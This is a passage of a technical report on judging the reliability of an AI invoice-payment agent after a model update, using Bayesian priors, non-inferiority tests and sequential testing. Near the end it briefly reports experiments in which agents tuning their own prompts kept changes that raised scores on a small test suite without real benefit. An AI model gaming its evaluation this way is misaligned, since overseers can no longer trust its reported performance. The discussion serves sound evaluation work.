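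and σ² is the variance of a single measurement. The old data then count as n × w observations, which can never exceed m. If m is 1,000, a record of 4,600 counts as about 820 and a record of 46,000 as about 980. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, but the same limit applies to any old record. More payments by the old model reduce the uncertainty about the old model, and leave the uncertainty about the update as it was. So a company shouldn't settle on "a quarter" as its standard discount, because a longer record needs a smaller weight.

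### The mixture prior

An update may barely change how the agent handles invoices, or change it so much that the old record is irrelevant. A mixture prior gives each possibility a probability. Weber and colleagues describe a version that Schmidli and colleagues developed in 2014 to guard against earlier trials that turn out to be misleading.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the old record applies to the new version and a 10% chance that it doesn't. The prior is

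0.9 × Beta(1, 4601) + 0.1 × Beta(1, 1).

Beta(1, 4601) is the uniform prior updated with the 4,600 clean payments. When the new version's results arrive, the company calculates how probable they were under each part of the mixture and gives more weight to the part under which they were more probable.

Under the uniform distribution, every number of wrong payments from 0 to 300 is equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/301, or 0.33%. Under Beta(1, 4601), the probability of no wrong payments is 4,601/4,901, or 93.9%. Each further mistake multiplies this by a small fraction:

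- for one wrong payment, 93.9% × 300/4,900 = 5.7%;
- for two, 5.7% × 299/4,899 = 0.35%;
- for three, 0.35% × 298/4,898 = 0.021%.

By Bayes' theorem, the new probability that the old record is irrelevant is

(0.1 × 0.33%) / (0.1 × 0.33% + 0.9 × probability if the record applies).

| Wrong payments in 300 | Probability if old record applies | Probability if irrelevant | Updated probability of irrelevance |
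|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 0.33% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.33% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.021% | 0.33% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.0013% | 0.33% | 97% |

Two wrong payments barely change the company's belief about whether the old record still applies, because both parts of the mixture gave that result nearly the same probability. A third makes the old record more likely irrelevant than not, and raises the average estimate of the pfd from about 1 in 670 to about 1 in 115. This sudden change is useful if an update can break the agent, but it also means that one disputed invoice could decide the outcome.

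The company should be suspicious of the top row. After 300 clean payments, the company's 10% doubt has fallen almost to zero, and the 95% upper bound is 0.0006, the same as if it had counted the old record in full. Even if it had started with 50% doubt, that doubt would have fallen to 0.4%.

The doubt disappears so quickly because the uniform distribution poorly describes what could go wrong. It gives a 99% probability to a pfd above 1 in 100, and 300 clean payments are strong evidence against that. The company is more likely to worry about a model that fails once in 300 invoices, which would have a 37% chance of passing the trial without a mistake.

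Suppose it replaces the uniform part with Beta(1, 99), whose average pfd is 1 in 100. Under that part, the probability of 300 clean payments is 99/399, or 25%, so observing them leaves a 2.9% probability that the old record is irrelevant. The 95% bound barely changes, but the 99% bound rises from 0.00095 to 0.0026. A company that wants high confidence should therefore consider how the new model might fail as carefully as how likely the old record is to apply.

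### Where the weight could come from

The FDA asks drug companies to justify borrowing old data by showing how relevant the data are. The companies should consider whether the patients, treatments and outcomes are similar, whether researchers measured the outcomes in the same way, how recent the data are, and what has changed since. The invoice company would do well on some of these, because its suppliers are the same and it can check payments in the same way. But the models correspond to the treatments, and the company knows very little about how the old and new models differ.

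A better source is the history of earlier updates. The company could replay the same set of invoices, with known correct answers, through several past versions and record the failure rate of each. It could use those rates to estimate τ for a hierarchical model. For a mixture prior, it could define what makes an old record irrelevant, such as a fivefold rise in failures, and count how often that happened. If it happened in one of ten updates, a uniform prior gives an estimated probability of (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17%, for the next update. If it never happened in ten updates, the estimate is still 8%.

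The accuracy of these estimates depends on the replays. To recognise a fivefold rise from 1 in 1,000, the company needs thousands of checked invoices for each version, and the provider may already have retired the older versions. The company could share results with other customers, but their invoices may differ from its own. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a study for Finland's nuclear regulator, points out that such differences in operational profile limit the use of experience from elsewhere.

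The company needs to know how often updates cause regressions much smaller than 2.6%, and published benchmarks are too coarse to show this. The lowest loss rate in Sheng and Lu's results is 2.6%. At that rate, the new invoice model would have made about eight mistakes in 300 payments, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of making none, so the clean trial is already good evidence against a regression that large.

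The order of the versions also poses a problem. Hierarchical models usually assume that the members of a family are exchangeable, meaning the assessor has no reason beforehand to expect one to do better than another. But people do expect newer AI models to be better, and in most of Sheng and Lu's comparisons they were. The FDA suggests building known differences of this kind into the statistical model and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. The company could include a trend across releases, but it would then need even more past versions to estimate it.

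### The weight is partly a guess

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the "major criticism" of the power prior is that the weight is difficult to choose, and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* adds that it can be hard to get a weight from experts. In the invoice example, a weight of 0.25 supports a pfd below 1 in 480 and a weight of 0.5 supports one below 1 in 870, but the two payment records don't show which weight is right.

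In Ibrahim and Chen's own example, the conclusion depends on how the weight given to the old data is set. They analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. They gave the weight a prior distribution so that the data could influence it. When the average of that distribution was 0.98, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.77 to 0.14, which includes zero. When they raised the average to 0.99 and narrowed the distribution, the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which excludes zero. The interval moved only slightly, but a reader looking for evidence that the drug worked would have reached a different conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several settings rather than relying on one.

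The company can also work backwards to find the weight it would need to claim a pfd below 1 in 1,000 with 95% probability. For that claim, b must be about 2,995, so the old record must count as roughly 2,700 payments, which requires a weight of 0.59. Managers can then discuss whether an old payment should count for more than half a new one, which is easier than debating the weight in the abstract.

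A company will be tempted to choose a generous weight. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, share the concern that a favourable prior could bring in optimistic assumptions. They ask researchers to state the prior clearly and enable readers to assess its influence on the result. The FDA wants companies to specify the prior in advance, and says it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the old trials. The invoice company already knows its old record is clean, but it can still set the weight before it tries the new model.

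Korhonen and colleagues note that the prior's influence fades as new results accumulate. Here it fades slowly. After 4,600 clean payments by the new model, the upper bound with full weight on the old record would still be half the bound without it. By then, the company would have little need for the old record.

### Are software versions alike enough?

Nuclear engineers have used two-stage hierarchical models to assess safety systems. Littlewood and colleagues object to applying them to software because an assessor must specify a full prior distribution for the parameters that describe the family, which is already hard with evidence from one system. They also doubt that anyone can realistically describe their beliefs about every possible relationship between the reliabilities of several systems.

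Their other objection, which Littlewood and Strigini raised in 1993, is that similarity is hard to show for software. They accept that the case for similarity is stronger when a new system replaces an old one and does the same job in the same environment, as the new invoice model does. But the company then has only one predecessor rather than a family of similar systems, so it can't use past systems to check its assumption about the spread.

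A company that rents its AI model must therefore mostly assume the similarity between versions that a hierarchical model requires. A small τ estimated from a few uneventful updates would not rule out a very different version next time.

It is also unsafe to use the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one, as a weight of 1 does. Littlewood and colleagues prove that, even when the company is certain the new version is no worse, this prior can make the new version look more reliable than that belief justifies once it starts to build a clean record. They propose a method that avoids a full prior and uses only the few beliefs an assessor can defend.

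## What follows from believing the new version is no worse?

Littlewood and colleagues build their method around a no-worse-than claim, which is a stated degree of confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one:

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c.

If c is 0.9, the assessor is 90% confident that the new version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old version's. The claim compares overall failure rates, so it can be true even if the new model mishandles some invoices that the old one paid correctly. French railway law and the FDA's device rules rely on similar ideas of equivalence, but Littlewood and colleagues found no earlier work on what a given level of confidence implies about reliability.

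### The worst case before any tests

Suppose the company knows that the old pfd is exactly p. With probability c, the new pfd is at most p. With probability 1 − c it is higher, and since the assessor hasn't said how much higher, the new model might fail every time. The expected pfd is the average over everything the assessor considers possible, and it equals the chance that the next payment goes wrong. It is at most

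c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c.

If p is 0.001 and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.101. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt about the update, so a better old record would hardly reduce it.

The company doesn't know the old pfd exactly. Littlewood and colleagues' main numerical example fits the invoice agent, because their assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is below 0.001. That leaves a 1% doubt about the old version, in addition to the 10% doubt about the update. In the worst case the two doubts don't overlap, so the probability that the new pfd is below 0.001 is only 89%. The worst-case expected pfd is then 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or about 0.111.

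### How clean tests change the answer

A new model that fails on everything would fail its first test, so even a short trial improves this bound a lot. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the improvement with conservative Bayesian inference:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Here there are two: 99% confidence that the old pfd is below 0.001, and 90% confidence that the new version is no worse.
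2. Many prior distributions for the two pfds agree with those beliefs. The assessor considers all of them.
3. The assessor updates each prior on the new version's test results.
4. The assessor reports the worst answer that any of them gives.

Nobody has to try every prior, because Littlewood and colleagues prove what the worst one looks like. It gives 89% probability to both versions having a pfd of exactly 0.001, and 11% to the new version having some higher pfd, z. If z is very high, clean tests soon rule it out. If z is only slightly above 0.001, it adds little to the average. The most damaging value lies in between, and after n clean tests it is

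z = (1 + nS)/(n + 1),

where S is the worst-case expected pfd. S is in turn the average of 0.001 and z, weighted by how well each explains the clean tests:

S = [0.89 × 0.999^n × 0.001 + 0.11 × (1 − z)^n × z] / [0.89 × 0.999^n + 0.11 × (1 − z)^n].

Solving the two equations together gives the results below. The row for 300 tests comes from applying the formula to the invoice company's trial, and the other rows are Littlewood and colleagues' figures.

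| Clean tests of the new version | Most damaging pfd, z | Worst-case expected pfd, S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0051 |
| 300 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |

Ten clean payments reduce the worst case from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 200, and 300 reduce it to about 1 in 870.

### Why the bound stops at 0.001

More testing hardly helps after that. Even if c were 1, the expected pfd would still be 0.001 after a million clean payments. The assessor said that the old pfd is probably below 0.001, but not how far below, so the worst prior puts it at exactly 0.001 and makes the new version no better. Test results can't lower the expected pfd further because they only shift probability among the values a prior allows, and this prior allows no value below 0.001.

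If someone ignored the old record and began with a uniform prior for the new version, their expected pfd after n clean payments would be 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.001 after about 1,000 payments. With only these two beliefs, the old record is useful early in the trial, but later it keeps the estimate higher than it would be if the record were ignored.

The floor disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old system contains no faults. Suppose this confidence is 50% and c is 0.9. The probability that both versions are fault-free must then be at least 0.5 + 0.9 − 1, or 40%. A fault-free system is more likely than any other to pass every test, so this lower bound rises as clean tests accumulate. The worst-case expected pfd falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean tests and to 0.000037 after 10,000.

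Believing the new version is no worse may be reasonable for a short piece of ordinary code, such as the block on duplicate invoice numbers, but not for a language model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rejects this belief for self-driving software because that software uses imperfect machine learning to do a complex task, as does an agent that reads invoices.

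If the company can instead defend a complete probability distribution for its beliefs about the old pfd, the floor drops to the value that the old pfd has a 1 − c chance of being below. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old pfd averages about 0.001, and the floor is about 0.0001 when c is 0.9 and about 0.00001 when c is 0.99.

### Why the old distribution is an unsafe prior

Using the old version's distribution as the new one's prior becomes optimistic once tests begin, even though it seems cautious because it gives the new version no credit for improvement. One of Littlewood and colleagues' examples shows how optimistic it becomes when the old pfd has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 0.001, and c is 1. The middle column of the table comes from the usual Bayesian formula, 0.9/(900.9 + n).

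| Clean tests, n | Expected pfd with the old distribution as prior | Worst case if the new version is certainly no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

The two answers are the same before testing. The cautious answer is 1.7 times as high as the other after 10,000 clean tests, and about three times as high after 100,000.

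To see why, take a simpler case in which the old model's pfd is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and the company uses those odds for the new model. A model that fails once in 100 payments has practically no chance of making 2,000 in a row correctly. After 2,000 clean payments, the company therefore concludes that the new pfd is about 1 in 10,000.

But suppose the update would leave a good model as it was and improve a bad one from 1 failure in 100 payments to 1 in 1,000. The new version is then certainly no worse than the old. A model that fails once in 1,000 payments has a 14% chance of making 2,000 without a failure, so the company can't dismiss that possibility, and the expected pfd is 0.00023. Under the old distribution, a bad model would fail once in 100 payments, and the trial would almost certainly expose it.

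### What supports a claim of improvement

Everything so far takes c as given. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, discuss where it could come from. They begin with IEC 61508, a general safety standard that accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. They describe six situations that could support a claim of improvement, three of which involve a changed system:

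- Developers build the new system to the same specification with better methods. This is evidence about what the methods usually produce. The new system could still be an unusually poor product of a good process, or the old one an unusually good product of a worse process.
- Developers fix known defects and leave everything else alone. The assessor's doubt should reflect how often fixes to similar systems have made them less reliable.
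- Developers add an independent safety check to the old system. Every failure of the new system would then have been a failure of the old one too, so the new pfd can't be higher unless the addition itself causes trouble.

The other three involve the same system in different conditions. For example, a company may have tested it on harder tasks than it will handle in use, or may be moving it to an environment with fewer difficult inputs.

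Replacing the model in an invoice agent resembles the first situation. The provider has probably improved its methods, but the company is relying on one particular model, and it gave the old model autonomy because that model's record was unusually good. The third situation would apply if the company kept its old model and added ordinary code that rejects any payment above the purchase order. The company could then defend a high value of c with little data.

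For repaired software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers fixing a bug succeed more often than they make things worse.

### Similar claims can support different conclusions

"The new version is probably no worse" can mean several things, and Salako and colleagues show that the differences matter. Suppose that, before seeing either version's results, the company is 90% confident that the old pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 and 95% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then makes 300 clean payments. Under one of Salako and colleagues' formulas, the lowest confidence the company can have that the new pfd is below 1 in 1,000 depends on the old record like this:

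| Clean payments by the old version | Lowest confidence that the new pfd is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 4,600 | 93% |
| 46,000 | 18% |

The old version's record raises confidence in the new version at first, but a record ten times as long removes most of that confidence. The company believes there is a 5% chance that the new version is worse, but hasn't specified the conditions under which it would be. The worst prior assigns that 5% to the case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses its target. The longer the old version runs without a failure, the more likely that case becomes. Salako and colleagues found the same effect in an example based on self-driving cars, where confidence in the new version began to fall after the old one had completed roughly 500 million runs without a failure.

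They expect readers to object to this prior, since experience rarely suggests that an excellent predecessor makes a successor inadequate. But the company's stated beliefs don't rule the prior out. The assessor should check whether the evidence supports a further belief that would rule it out, and whether the calculation contains a mistake. The prior may also be an extreme version of something plausible.

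It is natural to assume as well that the new version is 95% likely to be no worse, however good the old one is. Under this stronger assumption, the old version's clean record no longer changes the company's confidence that the new one is no worse. The assumption is reasonable for an added safety check, which can only remove failures from the system it protects, but not for a replacement model, because a better predecessor is harder to match. If the old agent fails once in 20,000 payments, a successor that fails once in 10,000 is worse, although it easily meets the company's target.

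A claim of improvement can also leave the amount of testing required unchanged. In another of the self-driving examples, the assessor was 90% confident that the car met a strict safety target in each of two cities. Also being 80% confident that the second city was no harder than the first did not reduce the testing required there. Salako and colleagues warn assessors against choosing whichever claim gives the most convenient result.

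### When the evidence itself is doubtful

All these calculations assume that one task's outcome doesn't affect another's. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. They add a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another, and again search for the worst prior. If the assessor allows any chance that outcomes cluster, confidence from a clean run rises and then falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

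In the extreme case, the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so a system that handles its first task correctly also handles all the others correctly. If its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of a clean run of any length. Ordinary explanations for a clean run become less likely as the run gets longer, because even a reliable system should eventually fail. Perfect correlation accounts for a long run as well as a short one, so it eventually becomes the most likely explanation.

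Few real systems behave like this, but the people checking them sometimes produce the same pattern. If nobody at the company would notice a duplicate payment, the record stays clean however many the agent makes. The tests may also all be easy. In one example from the follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 100,000 clean tests support a pfd below about 1 in 21,000 with 99% confidence if the outcomes are independent. A 0.35% doubt about clustering is enough to raise that bound to 1 in 10. A few observed failures can help, since a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation. The company could get similar reassurance about its reviewers by planting some wrong payments in the test records and seeing whether the reviewers find them.

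Salako and Zhao say that their model can't represent the effect of a software update. The invoice company therefore can't use this method to treat its doubts about the old record and its doubts about the update together.

Records that lack detail are also a problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An invoice log should therefore distinguish paying an invoice the agent should have held from holding one it should have paid.

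### Can anyone justify a value of c for a new language model?

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a well-supported value for c, but in its example the system doesn't change. A self-driving car has driven safely in a city through the winter and will continue in the summer. They set c at 0.9 because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving scenarios and 14% of winter ones. They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so a winter result counts for about an eighth as much as a summer one. They leave software updates to future work.

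A company can't look up how a new model differs from the old one. The closest evidence is how earlier updates turned out, which depends heavily on what researchers measured. Accuracy rose in 29 of Sheng and Lu's 30 comparisons, which suggests a c above 0.9. Scores fell in 47.5% of Fan and colleagues' comparisons of truthfulness, bias and similar qualities, which suggests a c near 0.5. Neither study measured failures on routine work at rates near 1 in 1,000. The company would get better evidence by running its own checked invoices through past versions, if it has enough of them.

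It must also take the old agent's record into account when setting c. Someone who is 90% confident that a new model will beat a typical old one should be less confident that it will match one that has made 4,600 payments without a failure.

A value between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore seems defensible for a routine update from the same provider, but a more precise value does not. The next table shows how much the choice of value matters. It applies Littlewood and colleagues' formula to the invoice agent. It assumes a uniform prior for the old version, updated on its 4,600 payments, and 300 clean payments by the new model. The last column gives the probability, under the worst prior, that the new model fails about once in 220 to 280 payments.

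| c | Worst-case expected pfd | Remaining chance of a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 780 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 1 in 1,600 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,800 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 4,600 | 0.4% |

If the company mainly cares about its average losses, a rough value of c is good enough. Even at a c of 0.5, it should expect at most six wrong payments in the next 4,600, compared with about 15 if it ignored the old record and gave the new model a uniform prior. But if it wants to be 99% confident that the new model fails less than once in 1,000 payments, the answer depends almost entirely on c, and 300 clean payments are not enough at a c of 0.9.

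### Is the method too pessimistic to use?

An assessor who can defend only part of a prior can need far more evidence than one who assumes all of it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from a uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean tasks give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be clean. They then suppose that the assessor can defend only three statements about the probability of failure on demand, each of which agrees with that prior. The assessor then needs about 39,000 to 47,000 clean tasks to reach the same conclusion. A company that updates its model every few months might never complete that many tasks on one version.

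Salako and Muhammad reply that the calculation is only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations permit. If the result looks absurd, either the stated beliefs leave out some evidence or the evidence really is that weak. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the company must still find beliefs that are both strong enough to help and defensible, and a business renting a model has little to base them on. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a compromise for language models by using a set of priors and reporting the range of answers they give.

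The company could also ask a smaller question, whether the new model is likely to get through its next few hundred payments. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar approach for a new type of aircraft. On the first day, regulators need enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than evidence covering the whole service life. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

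Littlewood and colleagues accept that their estimates will sometimes be too cautious to use directly, and recommend them as a check on more optimistic methods. The assessor takes the optimistic answer and works out how large c must be to justify it. If the invoice company counts all 4,600 old payments as if the new model had made them, its expected pfd after the trial is about 1 in 4,900. The cautious method gives that answer only if c is almost exactly 1, so a manager who wants to keep the whole record has to argue that the new model is practically certain to be no worse.

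## How much fresh testing is enough after a model change?

A company needs fresh evidence unless it can argue that its new model is almost certainly no worse than the old one. It can collect much of this evidence before the new model pays anyone. Ge and colleagues describe a proposal to promote a new agent version in stages, from replay and an isolated test environment to a small live release, independent review and wider use, with conditions for going back. The later stages cost more, but they can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss.

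### From stored cases to real payments

The cheapest method is to replay stored cases. The company gives the new model its old invoices and compares each decision with the answer it now knows to be correct. If the new model handles all 4,600 paid invoices correctly, the company can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,500 invoices of that kind. This requires no assumption about how the two versions are related, because the test measures the new model directly. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 7,605 trials that cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but estimates that a complex task on a frontier model costs $5 to $15. Replaying 4,600 invoices could therefore cost from about $140 to $69,000, depending on the agent.

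Replay is harder when a task takes several steps. The old agent's log contains only the purchase orders it looked up, and the new model may ask for a different one. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every model call and tool call in an agent's run. A developer can run some steps with new code and take the rest from the recording. If the rerun calls a recorded step more or fewer times than before, the replay stops with an error. Replaying every step requires no model calls, but it only repeats the old model's answers, so it doesn't test the new model. After a model change, the company should run the new model live against a copy of its records as they stood on the invoice date.

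A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that the company runs after every change. It takes more work to build, since people must choose the cases and decide what counts as correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set of core tasks and past failures. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but they must still follow every rule the old ones followed.

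Chawla and Koul's test suite covers six incidents, including an invoice in the wrong currency and a payment to a substituted account. To see what the suite could catch, they made 192 small changes to the code that guards against these incidents. The tests caught 51 of the changes, including every one that would have let a recorded mistake happen again. They missed the other 141, and no test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of those, because each recording covers only one input.

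In shadow running, the new version works on live tasks beside the old one, and the company records the new version's decisions without acting on them. This covers suppliers and document types that the stored cases lack. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version tested on a past workload may not cope with the current one. Staff can concentrate on invoices where the versions disagree, but they should also check some where they agree, since both may be wrong. Shadow running can't show what happens after the new model acts. For example, if the new agent would respond to a rejected payment by sending it twice, that mistake won't appear in the shadow log.

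The most expensive method is to give the new version a small share of real work, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls a canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That may be enough for a busy website, but the invoice agent handles only about 25 invoices a day. A tenth of its work over two days is 5 invoices, and a model that fails on 1 invoice in 100 has a 95% chance of getting all 5 right. At that rate, collecting 300 payments would take four months, while shadow running would produce 300 decisions in 12 days.

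*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) suggests shadow running or human approval instead of a live release for agents that change records or trigger outside processes. Going back to the old version won't recover money already sent, so staff should approve the new model's first real payments.

### The non-inferiority test

If both versions get 95 of 100 test tasks right, that doesn't show they are equally good, because a test this small often misses a drop of several points. The company first has to decide how large a drop would matter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated in advance how large a drop would matter.

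A non-inferiority test starts from that limit, called the margin. The company assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and rejects this assumption only if it would make the observed results very unlikely. Suppose the old version succeeds on 95% of tasks and the margin is 2 percentage points. The company wants at most a 5% chance of passing a version that is 2 points worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%.

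If the two versions do separate sets of tasks, the number needed for each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the success rate and m is the margin. Here this is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 1,470 tasks per version.

If both versions do the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree affect the comparison. With d as the share of such tasks, the formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m².

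If the versions disagree on 4% of tasks, the test needs 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or about 620 tasks. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 9.5% of tasks, and testing both versions on the same tasks would not reduce the number of runs needed.

In a test with 620 tasks, the company should expect the old and new versions to get different results on about 25. The new version would pass if it lost 14 tasks that the old one got right (negative flips) and gained 10, but fail if it lost 15 and gained 9. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes a pass as a decision with a controlled error rate, not as proof that the true difference is within the margin.

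The number of tasks rises quickly if the versions disagree more often or the margin is smaller:

| Share of tasks with different results | Margin | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points | 620 |
| 4% | 1 point | 2,470 |
| 13% | 2 points | 2,010 |
| 26% | 2 points | 4,020 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 12,400 |

The median shares Liu and Han found on hard programming tasks were 13% after they reran an unchanged agent and 26% after they swapped its model. A company would need about 2,000 such tasks just to show that an unchanged agent is no more than 2 percentage points worse when rerun.

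The last row is closest to the invoice agent. If the old version fails on 1 invoice in 1,000, a margin of 2 percentage points would let the new one fail on 21 in 1,000. A margin of 0.1 points would still let the failure rate double, and testing for it would take 12,400 invoices, more than a year's work. Using the old record as a prior could reduce the number of invoices needed, but only under the assumptions described earlier.

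These figures also assume that the new version is exactly as good as the old one. If it is really 1 point worse, the test needs about 2,470 tasks instead of 620 to have an 80% chance of passing it with a 2-point margin. Singh applies the same formula to equivalence tests, which must also rule out an improvement larger than the margin. With the number of tasks the formula gives, those tests have only about a 60% chance of passing, and reaching 80% takes roughly 40% more tasks.

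Several mistakes can spoil the comparison:

- The company might choose tasks by looking at the old version's results. A replay of the 4,600 clean payments, for example, can only count against the new version, although the old one might fail some of them on a second attempt.
- It might grade the versions differently. In one of Singh's checks, changing how the software extracted answers moved a model's score from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing a word the model had written.
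- It might treat related tasks, such as invoices from one supplier, as independent. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the test to such clustered data.
- It might apply a fresh margin at every update, which lets small losses add up, as Lonkar shows.

### Tests that can stop early

The company would like to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. But if it runs an ordinary test after every batch, the chance of a false positive grows with each look at the data. With five evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate gives a false positive about 14% of the time. A group sequential test fixes the number of looks in advance and applies a stricter threshold at each. Pocock's version uses a threshold of about 1.6% at each of five looks, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

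Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of models that interpret images and text. When two models' scores differed by more than 2 points, the method usually cut testing by at least 60%. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, unless the researchers allowed testing to stop once the results showed that the difference was within 2 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, also reports that close models may need almost the full set of tests. Successive versions of a good invoice agent are likely to be close, so they may need nearly full testing too.

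Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj uses, compares two failure rates. Suppose the company would accept a model that fails 1 in 1,000 decisions and reject one that fails 1 in 100, and it tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting the better model and a 5% chance of accepting the worse one. The new model starts with a score of 0. Each correct decision adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009, and each wrong one subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3. The company accepts the model if the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the score falls to −2.94.

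A model that makes no mistakes passes after 326 decisions. One mistake adds about 254 decisions, and two mistakes in roughly the first 180 end the test. Bhardwaj reports that the method cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments with five models. *AgentAssay* also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", for a test that ends before there is enough evidence for a pass or a fail.

Another kind of test stays valid however often the company checks the results. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains it as a bet. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, each time the two versions disagree, stakes half the current total on the new version being right. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Eight wins in a row would reach that total. Passing this test shows that the new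 version is better, which is more than a company needs to show if it only wants to avoid a decline.

A test that lets evaluators check the results as often as they like requires stronger evidence to reach a conclusion. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), such a test left five of nine pairs of neighbouring models undecided, one more than a test applied once.

ZayxShawn's experiments also show the danger of tuning an agent against its own test suite. Some agents kept every prompt change that raised their score on a small test. When no real improvement was available, these agents made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no benefit on separate questions. A company that rewrites its prompt until the new model passes the suite has the same problem, so it should test the final version on invoices it didn't use while rewriting.

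### Choosing which tests to rerun

A paired comparison depends only on the cases where the two models disagree, so Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, they removed almost half of MMLU-Pro while keeping most of the questions that flipped, and their test could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 points. But they were comparing models with versions optimised to run more efficiently. For upgrades to a new model, Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that reliably predicts which cases will flip, so the company might remove cases that would have flipped.

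She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. Using 574 past runs, they tested ways to estimate the full score from fewer questions. With 200 questions, choosing each question based on the previous answers gave an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a fixed set covering the range of difficulty and 1.8 for random selection.

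She and Lin also tried rerunning only the questions whose results had been unstable and keeping the old verdicts for the rest. This was less accurate than choosing questions at random, even though most of the runs followed modest changes to one agent. When they reran 69% of the questions, the error was 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a random selection of about the same size. They recommend choosing a new subset after a material model change and sometimes running the full benchmark. They measured errors in the overall score, not how many regressions a subset would miss.

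An overall score can also hide a decline in one kind of work. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) sorted software problems into groups on which an agent behaved similarly. When the agent moved from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus, its overall success rate rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but it fell in 7 of the 52 groups. Some of those declines may be noise, because a group could contain as few as five problems and one extra failure counted as a decline.

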